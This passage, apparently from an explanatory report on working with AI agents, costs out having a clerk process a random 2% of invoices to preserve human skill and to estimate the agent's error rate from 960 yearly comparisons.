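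Like Mitchell and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues want people to keep doing some of the work themselves, despite the lost efficiency. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers already work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The accounts department could give a clerk a random 2% of its 4,000 monthly invoices. At the earlier prices of $6.00 per invoice for a clerk and $0.40 for an agent run, this would cost about $450 a month more than giving them all to the agent.

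The same 80 invoices can also test the agent if the agent and the clerk both process them, as in the earlier trial. After a year, the department would have 960 independent comparisons. If the agent made no errors in them, the department could rule out an error rate above about 0.3%, provided the model and its set-up had not changed.
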